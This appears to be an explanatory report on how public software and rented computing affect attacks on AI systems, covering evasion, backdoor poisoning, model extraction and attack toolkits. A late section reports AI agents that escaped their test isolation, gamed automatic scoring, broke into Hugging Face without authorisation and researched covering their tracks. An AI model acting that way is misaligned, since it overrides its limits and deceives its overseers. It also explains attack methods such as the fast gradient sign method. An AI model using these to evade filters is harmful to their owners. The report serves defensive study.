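# How open-source software and cloud computing help attackers of AI systems, and what openness and access control do about it

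## AI systems, their attackers, and what is public or rented

Machine-learning systems are programs that learn their behaviour from patterns in data. Companies use them to sort photographs, screen payments, steer cars and answer questions. People attack them, for example to get a forbidden picture past a filter or to find out whose medical records were used to train a model. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them.

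Open-source software and cloud computing both affect how hard the attacks are. Much of the software behind AI is open source, so anyone may read, change and reuse the code under its licence. Developers also publish many trained models and datasets. Cloud computing lets customers rent powerful computers over the internet, or send questions to a model that runs on someone else's computers. Attackers can use all of these resources, and the systems they attack also depend on them.

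### The parts of an image filter

An image filter is a simple AI system that estimates how likely a picture is to show nudity, violence or other content a website wants to keep out. Amazon, Google and OpenAI each offer one as an online service. The dating company Bumble built its own, Private Detector, which blurs a suspected nude photograph in a chat and lets the recipient decide whether to look. Bumble released a version for others to use in October 2022, according to *'Private Detector'*, an article by INHOPE, an association of internet hotlines.

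Development starts with training data, in this case pictures labeled lewd or not lewd. Bumble gathered its pictures through its own apps. Only about 0.1% of users send lewd images, but the apps have enough users to yield many of them. The company included legs and arms among the harmless pictures so that the filter would learn not to flag them.

Training code runs the pictures through a model, compares the model's answers with the labels, and adjusts its parameters so that the next answers are closer to the labels. Parameters are the internal numbers that turn a picture into an answer. According to *Hacking AI*, Lohn's 2020 primer for policymakers, a model can have anywhere from a few parameters to hundreds of billions. Developers rarely write all the code themselves. Bumble used TensorFlow, a free library of machine-learning routines, and EfficientNetV2, a published network design. It trained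 the model in its own data centres on GPUs, graphics processors that do many calculations in parallel. A company without such machines would rent them.

Training produces a file of parameters, called the weights. Anyone who has this file and the code to run it has the filter, and doesn't need the training pictures. Serving software loads the weights onto a server, accepts pictures and returns results. Customers of an online filter reach that server only through an application programming interface (API), a fixed address and message format that their own software uses to send pictures and receive results. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, shows the result for one frame of a war film, which was flagged for violence with a score of about 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 and scored about 0.38 for graphic violence.

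| Part | Usually open source? | Usually in a cloud? | Bumble's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No, though public datasets exist | Often | Private |
| Training code | The libraries are; the company's own code often is not | Often, on rented GPUs | Public code; the company's own data centres |
| Weights | Not for most paid services | Yes, on the provider's servers | Public, in the released version |
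| Serving software | Often | Yes | TensorFlow Serving, which is public |
| Customer interface | No, but any customer may query it | Yes | None in the release |

### Open code, open weights and open data

Bumble described its release as open source. It put the training code, a ready-to-run model and a checkpoint on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights that others can train further on their own pictures. Bumble released all of this under the Apache License, which allows anyone to reuse it. The company kept the training pictures, so its filter has open code and open weights but not open data.

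Yahoo had made a similar choice with an earlier filter, publishing the model but withholding the pictures "due to the nature of the data" (The Register, 2016). The article pointed readers who wanted to train their own filter to Open Images, a Google dataset that lists the web addresses of about nine million pictures. Open Images is open data, so anyone can train on it, whether or not a finished model comes with it.

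The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has a stricter test for AI. It requires the code, the parameters and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers may withhold data that they cannot share, but they must describe where it came from and how they selected and labelled it. Bumble's white paper describes its pictures in about a paragraph, which falls well short of that. Researchers often use "open source" more loosely. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) applies it to models whose developers have published the parameters and usually the training code, even if nobody outside knows exactly which data went in. The parameters matter more to an attacker than what the release is called, because anyone who has them can run and study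 the model in private.

Public weights mostly circulate through model hubs, websites where anyone can upload or download trained models. Hintersdorf and colleagues name Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and PyTorch Hub. Packages, which are bundles of reusable code, circulate through registries such as PyPI, the index for the programming language Python. A single command downloads a package and the other packages it needs. An attacker who plants something harmful in a package or model file can reach everyone who installs or loads it. This is a supply-chain attack, which compromises a component the victim uses instead of attacking the victim directly.

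### Rented machines and hosted models

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard definition. It describes a shared pool of computing resources that customers reach over a network and can obtain or release "with minimal management effort or service provider interaction". A customer can start a server without contacting anyone at the provider. The provider meters each customer's use and typically charges for it.

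Mell and Grance sort cloud services by how much the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service, which includes rented GPU servers, the customer rents processing power, storage and networks and can run any software on them, including the operating system. With platform as a service, the customer supplies an application and the provider manages the machines and operating systems that run it. With software as a service, the customer only uses a finished application, through a web browser or a program interface.

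A hosted model is software as a service in this sense, because the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and sells or gives away the model's outputs. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a filter for text and images that is free up to a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a customer may send in a given time. The document describes the training data only in outline, as public material from the internet, information from partners, and contributions from users and paid trainers. Customers can learn a good deal about how the filter behaves, but they cannot download the model.

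### What attackers want, and how they go about it

Security specialists sort attacks by the property they damage. An attack on integrity makes a system give wrong answers. An attack on confidentiality reveals something its owner meant to keep hidden, such as the weights or the training data. An attack on availability slows or stops the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of the field, uses the same scheme but calls confidentiality "privacy". For generative systems, which produce text or images, it adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's limits on what the model will produce.

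Evasion, the most common attack on integrity, changes the input rather than the model. Lohn took a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University, which a common image-recognition model had labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. A short program then altered many pixels by amounts too small for people to notice easily, and the model labelled the building a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Someone could alter a nude photograph in the same way to get it past a filter. High accuracy gives little protection against this. Bumble reports more than 98% accuracy for its filter, but that figure comes from production-like conditions and does not measure accuracy on pictures altered to fool the filter.

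Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. The attacker alters the training data, or the model itself, to introduce a fault. In an example from Hintersdorf and colleagues, the attacker adds pictures containing a white square to the training set and gives them all the same false label. The finished model handles ordinary pictures normally, which makes the fault hard to notice, but it gives the attacker's label to any picture containing the square. A fault triggered by a specific signal in this way is called a backdoor. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that changing less than 10% of the data is enough for many applications. Poisoning can also be an attack on availability, if the aim is to make the model useless for everyone.

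In model extraction, the attacker sends a hosted model many inputs, records the outputs and uses them to build a close copy. A rival could copy a paid image filter this way and stop paying for it. According to Lohn, the copy also makes every other attack easier to prepare, and this use matters more for security. A model that an attacker holds to prepare other attacks is called a surrogate model.

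Other attacks on confidentiality target the training data. In membership inference, an attacker who already holds some data about a person tries to find out whether that person's record was in the training set. This works because models tend to behave differently on examples they have trained on, often by being more confident. Hintersdorf and colleagues give the example of a hospital that trains a model on its patients' records to predict cancer. If the attacker finds that a person's record was in the training set, the attacker learns that the person was a patient there and has or had cancer. A related attack, model inversion, rebuilds typical training material from the model's responses. Lohn compares model inversion on a facial recognition system to a police artist gradually improving a sketch.

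Attacks on availability have drawn less research. One form is the energy-latency attack, in which the attacker sends inputs that take unusually large amounts of computation to process. Enough of these inputs could slow an online image filter for its other customers. Vassilev and colleagues note that the attacker needs only the ability to send queries.

An attacker with a stolen password needs no machine learning to log in to the server where the filter runs and copy the weights, edit the training data or switch the service off. Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to older cybersecurity taxonomies. For the filter's owner, that boundary is somewhat artificial, because a stolen weights file is an exact copy of the model, while extraction through the API usually gives only an approximate one.

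### White-box and black-box access

How much an attacker can do depends heavily on how much of the system they can see. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. NIST's definition of white-box access also requires full knowledge of the training data. Under that definition, someone who has downloaded Bumble's weights but not its training pictures has only "gray-box" access, which lies between white-box and black-box. Hintersdorf and colleagues use a looser, more practical definition, under which access is white-box if the attacker can compute gradients.

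A gradient shows how the model's answer would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. An attacker who has the weights on a private machine can calculate this for every pixel at once, make each pixel lighter or darker, whichever helps more, and repeat until the answer changes. Lohn's attack on the Healy Hall photograph worked this way, with a limit on how much any single pixel could change. The model's owner does not see this work, because no query reaches the owner's server.

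A black-box attacker has to find the useful direction by trial and error, so more detailed answers help. OpenAI's filter returns scores to many decimal places, so a customer can see whether a small change to a picture moved the score at all. Amazon's filter gives labels a confidence between 0 and 100, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel*, although by default it leaves out anything below 50. Google's service instead returns words on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", according to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, and many small changes to a picture would leave the word unchanged. Coarse answers slow this kind of search but don't prevent it. Hintersdorf and colleagues cite attacks that use only the predicted label.

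### Equipping the attacker and exposing the target

Public software and cloud services can equip an attacker with attack code to download, models to practise on and computing to rent. For the Healy Hall picture, Lohn used published techniques, a widely available model and a free GPU from Google's Colab service. Public software and cloud services can also expose the target. A filter built from shared packages inherits their flaws, and strangers can probe a system through its public API or get into a cloud server that has no password.

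By releasing its detector's weights, Bumble gave anyone a working model to practise attacks on. The release also exposes any website that installs the detector unchanged, because attackers of that site have white-box access to the exact model they want to fool. Bumble's own apps are less clearly exposed, because the company released "a version" of its detector, and the model in its apps may differ from the public one.

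The owner of a filter can reduce its exposure by replacing a flawed package, returning coarser scores or putting a password on a server, but has little control over attackers' equipment. The owner cannot withdraw attack code from the internet or decide who rents a GPU. If anyone can influence these, it is the people who publish the code and models and the companies that rent out the machines.

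## The claim that public tools and cheap computing remove the barriers to attack

Attack code and computing are both easy to get. Comiter (2019) argued in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* that this puts attacks on AI within reach of almost anyone. Harvard's Belfer Center published the report while he was a doctoral student in computer science at the university. In the section "Considerations of Practicality", he answered people who thought the techniques would be too difficult for most attackers.

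### Comiter's argument

Comiter's first premise is that software can hide technical difficulty. Deepfakes, which are fake videos made with AI, draw on advanced research in AI and image processing. Yet an app that reduced the work to dragging in files and clicking once let large numbers of people with no technical background make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. Comiter also cited the older example of simple tools that let people without technical skill join denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working.

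Comiter also argued that computing power was no longer scarce, since attack programs could run on a laptop or gaming computer, or use a cloud service. He thought this mattered most for individuals and groups outside government, because armies already expect a modern opponent to have computers.

Attack code was already public, too. Comiter pointed to CleverHans, a free library of attack methods, and wrote that turning such tools into a one-click program would be "a weekend project". In one program he imagined, an attacker would load a stolen dataset and get back inputs altered to fool the target. Another would connect to the API of an image filter and alter a forbidden picture so that it fooled the filter but looked unchanged to a person. For poisoning attacks that require a break-in, the attacker could reuse existing hacking methods. Comiter concluded that attacks on AI would be possible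 for "both advanced geopolitical adversaries and individuals, and everyone in between".

Comiter claimed that people could carry out such attacks but gave no count of actual attacks. Much of the argument rests on a comparison with deepfakes, which fits only in part. Someone making a deepfake works at home on material they already have. They can see whether the result looks right, and nobody is trying to stop them. Someone attacking an image filter has to get pictures to the filter and find out how it classified them, and the filter's owner may notice hundreds of nearly identical pictures and close the account.

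Both of Comiter's imagined programs assume this access, since one starts with a stolen dataset and the other with an open API. Elsewhere in the report, he wrote that strong conventional security makes some AI attacks harder, because attackers often need data or details of the model. This is in tension with his statement that cheap hardware "removes the last barrier" to easy attacks.

### Four barriers and what they cost

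A barrier to attack is anything an attacker must have or overcome. Four barriers cover most cases:

- Skill is the knowledge and working time needed to prepare an attack, including the time to learn a tool.
- Access is the ability to reach the target, for example by sending inputs and seeing the answers, or by getting hold of the weights or the training data.
- Computing is the use of machines powerful enough to prepare and run the attack.
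- Risk of identification is the chance that someone traces the attack to the attacker, multiplied by what that would cost the attacker.

Security researchers often assume that attackers weigh costs against gains. On that assumption, an attack pays when

*p* × *G* > *S* + *A* + *C* + *R*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *G* is the gain from a success. The four costs are skill (*S*), access (*A*), computing (*C*) and risk of identification (*R*).

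In a hypothetical example, a fraudster would gain $20,000 by getting past a company's filter and has a 0.3 chance of succeeding, so the expected gain is 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000.

| Cost (invented figures) | Attacker works from scratch | Attacker uses a toolkit and rented machines | Owner adds access controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | $15,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Access | $3,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
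| Computing | $5,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Risk of identification | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $24,000 | $4,700 | $6,700 |
| Expected gain minus total | –$18,000 | +$1,300 | –$700 |

The fraudster would lose $18,000 on average working from scratch, and so has no reason to try. A public toolkit and rented machines cut the costs by $19,300, which makes the attack profitable. The owner then adds access controls, such as identity checks and a cap on queries, which cost the attacker another $2,000. The attack is then unprofitable again, even though the toolkit is still free to download.

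In this example, public tools and cheap computing can reduce only two of the four costs. If both fell to zero, the fraudster would still face $4,000 in costs from access and the risk of identification, and the attack would pay only if a success were worth more than about $13,300. The owner could improve the filter instead of restricting access. If that lowered the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected gain would drop to $4,000, less than the $4,700 the attack costs with a toolkit.

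Attackers benefit from reusing an attack on many targets. If a specialist spends $15,000 writing an attack and uses it against 100 similar filters, the skill costs $150 per filter. Access and the risk of identification are harder to spread across targets, because each new target requires a new account and adds another chance of getting caught.

A profitable attack may still not be the attacker's best option. Suppose a crude trick, such as covering part of a picture, costs $1,000 in all and works one time in five. It would bring in $3,000 on average after costs, compared with $1,300 for the attack with the toolkit. A sensible fraudster would still choose the crude trick, even though the toolkit has made the sophisticated attack profitable. This reasoning applies to people who attack for money. An intelligence service or a vandal would value success and getting caught differently.

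### What attackers did to working filters

Attackers do usually seem to choose the crude trick. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compared academic research with what companies see. The team came from two universities and three companies, including Meta and Norton. The title refers to the gradients that white-box attackers use. The idea for the paper followed a 2022 research seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

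The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI systems that failed or caused harm. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then studied three cases from industry.

One was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that each mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as those that send many queries to learn how the detector responds. Deep learning, the kind of model that most academic attacks target, is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and does not come immediately, so a spammer may get no useful feedback or may not know that a model was involved. Comiter's imagined program for attacking an API would get little information it could use from such a system.

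Another case involved a security company's detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, so human experts had to sort them. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed these pages by hand and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They looked more closely at a small part of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. They found no evidence that anyone had used gradients. The project page of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

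The third case was a public contest in 2021, in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past a detector that they could only query. The team with the fewest queries won, with 320, but it was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that counting queries is a poor way to measure the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out the time people spend.

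Researchers had mostly ignored the time people spend on an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them, 78 of which dealt only with deep learning. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour. Only half had published their code, so an attacker who wanted to use a method from the other half would have had to write the code from the paper's description.

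Comiter's weekend project also looks optimistic to at least one practitioner. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote that the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious signs, not calculating an adversarial example. A one-click program that leaves the same marks on every picture would give defenders something to look for.

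The case studies could miss successful gradient attacks, however. The 9,000 phishing pages were those on which the detector was unsure, so a page would not have been in the sample if an attacker had used gradients well enough to make the detector confident that it was harmless. The incident database could also miss such attacks, because a successful adversarial example can look like an ordinary mistake by the model. Apruzzese and colleagues say of gradient attacks by real attackers that "we cannot prove it (yet)" and call for better forensic methods. The case studies do show that simple tricks work against commercial detectors, which gives attackers little reason to try anything harder.

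More recent papers have not overturned this finding, though they add little direct evidence about criminals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that look for intruders in network traffic, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and reports no new search. It argues that such attacks are hard in practice because outsiders cannot see the system's parameters or query it freely, and because the traffic measurements depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change one at will. It describes simple blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model and no queries, as the most practical attacks.

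Attackers can also search systematically for weak points without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested attacks on a malware detector in commercial use. The attack first uses gradients to find the parts of a file worth changing, then tries various changes and keeps the best. The researchers point out that an attacker could skip the gradients, try random changes and keep whichever worked best. This less directed search should take more attempts, but cheap computing makes them affordable if the attacker has a copy of the detector or a similar model. If the attacker can only query the detector over the internet, its owner can see every attempt.

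### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build AI systems how much of those systems outsiders can access. The anonymous survey ran between April and July 2023 and asked each person to describe one project. Of the 271, 201 answered every question.

About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs and see the outputs but gave them neither the weights nor the training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders none of this access. White-box evasion was possible on only 4.1% of the systems, and black-box evasion on 34.6%.

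The number of queries a system allows also matters. Among respondents, 36.5% allowed outsiders none, about 15% allowed fewer than 100, and about 15% set no limit. Few chose a limit in between, though many research papers assume one. In eight of the black-box evasion papers that Grosse and colleagues compared, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000, which would be enough for these attacks.

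The same mismatch appears in research on poisoning. Thirteen of 16 papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues estimated that fewer than 10.7% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Most took either very little or a great deal from public sources. Just under half said they start from somebody else's model and train it further on their own data, so an attacker could tamper with the original model without touching the company's data.

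These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could reach. The survey grouped clients with employees rather than outsiders, so an attacker who becomes a paying customer may have more access than the survey's "outsiders". It also excluded people who work only with services such as ChatGPT, which anyone can query. Respondents volunteered, mainly through social media and online communities for AI workers, and more than three quarters of their companies had headquarters in North America or Europe.

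Grosse and colleagues found that all six kinds of attack they examined were possible on some real systems, and an earlier survey had found cases of evasion and poisoning outside the laboratory. But they object that researchers assume too much in the attacker's favor. Comiter's argument has a similar fault, because an app that attacks an open API is useless against the quarter of systems that outsiders cannot reach.

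### The ordinary break-in

Attackers may also bypass the model and target the computer it runs on. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), the security specialist Bruce Schneier predicted that insecure software would be the likely route into most machine-learning systems. He discussed a well-known experiment in which researchers made a plastic turtle that a model recognised as a gun, and suggested that an attacker could more easily break into the system and swap the labels for "turtle" and "gun". The software would not detect the swap, and the attack would work even if researchers found a complete defence against adversarial examples. He also suggested that breaking in and copying the model file is easier than model extraction.

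Schneier based his prediction on the history of encryption. Mathematicians have broken many ciphers, but outside academic papers, attackers mostly get around encryption through weak software, careless users or insecure networks. He expected the same to happen with machine learning as the science matured.

He also gave a reason for taking attacks on the model seriously. Someone who sends carefully chosen inputs to a model is using the service as intended, though for a different purpose, and has a much lower risk of identification than someone who breaks into a network. Such attacks might also scale better than break-ins, which an attacker has to carry out against one target at a time.

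If Schneier is right, Comiter's conclusion could hold even though attackers rarely use the AI tools he described. Tools for ordinary hacking are public too, and many people already know how to use them. But the owner of an AI system would then get more from patching software and protecting passwords than from making the model resistant to adversarial examples.

### What MITRE ATLAS records

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which can be used to check some of these claims. ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. For example, "Resource Development" is a tactic, and renting a server is one technique for achieving it.

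Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity label for the strength of the evidence behind it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three labels:

- "Feasible" means that researchers have shown that the technique works in an academic setting.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI system or in a red-team exercise, in which security staff play the part of attackers.
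- "Realized" means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

According to Cunningham (2026), who manages research at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, ATLAS now has a filter for the labels as well. The official data file for July 2026, MITRE ATLAS (2026), gives these labels to techniques that bear on Comiter's argument and Schneier's:

| What the attacker does | Entry in ATLAS | Label |
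|---|---|---|
| Obtains published code for attacking AI | Adversarial AI Attack Implementations | Realized |
| Develops a new attack on an AI system | Adversarial AI Attacks | Demonstrated |
| Prepares an attack on free or rented cloud machines | AI Development Workspaces | Demonstrated |
| Prepares an attack on ordinary consumer machines | Consumer Hardware | Realized |
| Buys access to AI models from a reseller | AI Service Proxies | Realized |
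| Practises on a ready-made public model | Use Pre-Trained Model | Feasible |
| Fools a model with altered or fake input | Evade AI Model | Realized |
| Logs in with someone else's credentials | Valid Accounts | Realized |
| Gets a victim to install a harmful package | Malicious Package | Realized |

The "Realized" label on the entry for published attack code supports Comiter's claim, but less strongly than it first appears to. The entry names three research libraries that attackers could repurpose: CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox. It also covers tools not designed for attacking AI, so the label does not show that a criminal has used any of the three libraries. The entry names no incident.

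The evidence for cloud workspaces is weaker. MITRE ATLAS notes that preparing an attack often takes expensive computing, and that attackers may try to get it anonymously from Google's free Colab service or from a commercial cloud. They may also spread the work over several workspaces to avoid detection. ATLAS labels all this only "Demonstrated". Real attackers may well have done it, since the victim can't see where an attack was prepared. The cloud provider could see the work, but would have to connect it with an attack on somebody else.

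The entry on evasion is labeled "Realized", but it is still consistent with the findings of Apruzzese and colleagues because it includes using a deepfake to fool a system that checks faces, which doesn't require that system's gradients. The table's conventional methods, stolen logins and harmful packages, both have the strongest label, as Schneier would have expected.

The labels record only whether something has happened, so a technique that one attacker used once gets the same label as one that criminals use every day. "Realized" also doesn't mean that the public tool was necessary or made the attack cheaper. An owner can use ATLAS to disprove a claim that no real attacker has used a technique, but not to estimate how likely the next attack is.

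### An attacker that brings its own skill

Everything so far assumes that a person has to supply the skill, even if a toolkit reduces how much they need. That assumption was weakened in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the model hub. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one.

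OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran them in an environment that should have isolated them from one another and from outside systems. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* (2026) reports that the agents compromised 41 workers, or server processes, in the production system behind Hugging Face's datasets.

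The attack lasted several days, and OpenAI had not authorised it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the attack. Two staff members of METR, an AI safety research organisation, and a contractor from Redwood Research produced the report. Shivam writes that the agents had first been looking for ways around the test's automatic scoring. According to Mint, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks were practically impossible, which left no honest way to succeed at them.

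The incident fits Schneier's prediction because it involved exposed credentials and software vulnerabilities, which are familiar problems in conventional security, and did not depend on adversarial examples. It also goes beyond Comiter's argument. His one-click program would still need someone to choose the target and the right tool, and to work out what to do when the tool failed. The agents did all this themselves, dividing the work among hundreds of copies.

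Such agents replace part of the cost of skilled labor with the cost of computing. A human specialist who spends days on a task that may be impossible is expensive, while an agent costs only the computing it uses. The total may still be high, since running 1,200 agents takes far more computing power than a gaming computer has. OpenAI supplied the machines, so the incident is weak evidence of what the same attack would have cost an outsider.

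The agents had to find a way into Hugging Face, as any intruder would, and they used weaknesses that a defender could have fixed. They also did "extensive research" on covering their tracks, according to Mint. But an agent has no savings to lose and cannot go to prison, so the threat of punishment can only deter the people who run it.

The incident is weaker evidence for Comiter's claim about individuals. The agents ran on an internal research model with reduced safeguards, which the public could not download or rent. Repeating the attack would take a model of similar ability that did not refuse the work, and enough computing power to run many copies of it. How much a lack of skill holds an individual back therefore depends largely on whether they can get such a model.

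## Public software for attacking models

Most public code for attacking machine-learning models comes in toolkits, free collections of published attacks that anyone can run on a model they have a copy of or can query. Examples include CleverHans, the library that Comiter named, Foolbox, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Researchers wrote these toolkits to test models, but when an owner uses one to measure how easily a filter can be fooled, it also produces pictures that fool the filter.

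### What a toolkit does

Developers build models with different libraries, each with its own commands. A toolkit puts each model in a wrapper, a few lines of code that give every model the same commands. One command returns the model's scores for a picture, for example, and another returns the gradient. A programmer can then write an attack once instead of rewriting it for each library. ART has wrappers for nine libraries, including the TensorFlow library that Bumble used, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018).

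The user then chooses an attack and a limit on how far it may change each picture. A looser limit makes the attack easier but the changes more visible. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard limit for colour photographs, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Finally, the toolkit compares the model's results on the original pictures with its results on the altered ones. Suppose a filter labels 95 of 100 ordinary pictures correctly, but only 12 once they are altered. The owner learns from this how much damage the attack does, while an attacker would simply keep the pictures that got through.

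Toolkits cover evasion far better than other kinds of attack. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 tools on GitHub. Of the attacks it recorded, 89.1% were evasion, and few were poisoning, backdoor or model extraction attacks.

### Who built the toolkits and who maintains them

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues started CleverHans in 2016, and Jonas Rauber and colleagues followed with Foolbox in 2017. Both are academic projects. IBM created ART and handed it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in June 2020. ART's developers intended it for researchers who compare new attacks and defences in large experiments, and for companies that build secure applications. Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) presented another toolkit for this kind of research in *advertorch v0.1*.

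The counts below come from Owotogbe and colleagues, who called a project active if its developers had changed the main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026.

| Toolkit | First code | Attacks | Defences | Latest code | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 2016 | 18 | 1 | 2023 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 2017 | 55 | 0 | 2024 | Inactive |
| ART | 2017 | 74 | 37 | 2025 | Active |
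| advertorch | 2018 | 30 | 7 | 2022 | Inactive |

Only five of the 28 tools were active. Owotogbe and colleagues estimated that half of such projects become inactive within about 3.4 years of starting. Popularity is a poor guide to maintenance, since CleverHans had the most GitHub stars (public bookmarks) in the group but was not actively maintained.

An inactive toolkit may still work, but old code gradually stops running as the libraries it depends on change. Carlini and colleagues tried to run the code for 211 published defences and got 46 working. Most of the failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions, and the team spent only a few hours on each before giving up. Someone who downloads CleverHans today may also have to repair it, so attacks are easier partly because unpaid or sponsored developers keep toolkits up to date.

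Security teams test language models with other tools, including NVIDIA's vulnerability scanner garak (*Auto-ART*, 2026) and Microsoft's PyRIT. Both send a model many test prompts and flag unsafe answers, so that developers can find problems before release.

### The calculation behind an attack

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show what the toolkits automate. Suppose a filter measures two features of a picture, *a* and *b*, and blocks the picture if this score is above zero:

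score = 2*a* − *b* − 0.5

A picture with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 scores 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the filter blocks it. The attacker can reduce the score by lowering *a*, which has a positive weight (2), and raising *b*, which has a negative weight (−1). Changing each input by 0.2 gives (0.8, 1.2) and a score of 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the filter lets the picture through.

The same method works for any number of inputs. If the attacker moves every input by a step *ε* against the sign of its weight, each input lowers the score by *ε* times the size of its weight, and the effects add up:

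fall in score = *ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

In the example, the score falls by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6. A step of about 0.167 would have been enough to bring it to zero.

Real pictures have far more inputs, so the steps can be tiny. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 and each weight has a size of 0.01. The sizes add up to about 1,505, so a step of 0.00033 in every value would cancel a score of 0.5. That step is about a twelfth of a level in an ordinary image file, which stores only whole levels from 0 to 255. A step of one whole level would lower the score by about 5.9.

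Random graininess of the same strength changes the score much less, because some of the changes raise it and others lower it. If the signs of the changes are random, the typical effect is *ε* times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Moving every value up or down by one level at random would typically shift this filter's score by about 0.015, almost 400 times less than the deliberate change. A filter can therefore classify grainy photographs correctly and still misclassify a deliberately altered picture that looks clean.

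A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but its gradient for a particular picture plays the same role. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, calculates the gradient once and moves each pixel one step in the direction given by the gradient's sign at that pixel. The rule for the fall in score holds only approximately, because the gradient changes as the picture changes. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one and keep the total change within the limit. Lohn's attack on the Healy Hall photograph worked this way.

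### What remains for the attacker

A toolkit mainly reduces the skill an attacker needs. The user doesn't have to work out the mathematics or write and debug the loop, and can try dozens of attacks one after another. The user still needs enough skill to write the wrapper, choose sensible settings and notice when an attack has failed for a technical reason.

Even with these toolkits, attackers are limited by their access to the model. Gradient-based attacks require white-box access, which was rare in the survey by Grosse and colleagues. The toolkits also include black-box attacks, but these take many queries, which the model's owner can count. Attackers can instead prepare the attack on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target.

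Attacks on cameras are harder still. An attacker who can upload a file made by a toolkit controls the exact colour values the model receives. To fool a camera, the attacker has to print or build an object, and the distance, angle and lighting then alter every value, so a change of one brightness level would disappear. Physical attacks are possible, and Comiter mentions glasses that researchers designed to defeat facial recognition. But such attacks require larger changes that work under varied conditions, as well as trials on real equipment.

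It is unclear how often criminals have used the toolkits. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) reported on a July 2022 workshop of specialists from industry, universities and government. They wrote that attacks had mostly taken place in research settings, with "some evidence" of real hackers exploiting weaknesses in deep learning systems. Neither that statement nor the MITRE ATLAS label for published attack code links a crime to a particular toolkit. Such a link would be hard to establish because an altered picture doesn't normally show which program made it.

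### Whether to publish attack code

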